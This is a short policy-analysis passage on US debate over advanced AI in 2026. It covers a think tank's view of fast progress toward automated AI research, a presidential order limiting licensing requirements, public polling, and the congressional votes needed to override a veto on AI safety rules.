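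Someone who accepts that progress is fast must still decide whether it is dangerous. The think tank IFP examined the employees' letter and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far this would accelerate AI's abilities or what risks would follow. Officials who agree on the forecast and the risks can also disagree about what to do, because some give more weight to security and others to innovation.

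The Trump administration takes advanced AI seriously, but wants to promote it as well as guard against it. Its June 2026 order treats the technology as a strategic asset and a means of attack, and forbids federal agencies to require licences or prior approval for AI products (Defense One, 2026). An earlier outline had asked developers to give the government access to new models 90 days before release, but after industry complaints the final version asked for 30. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world had a mixed response in September to Amodei's call for a slower pace.

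American voters are more worried about AI than their president is. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 elections, 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Four in five want safety rules even if these slow development. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats won at least 250 House seats and at least 56 Senate seats, so even voting together they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
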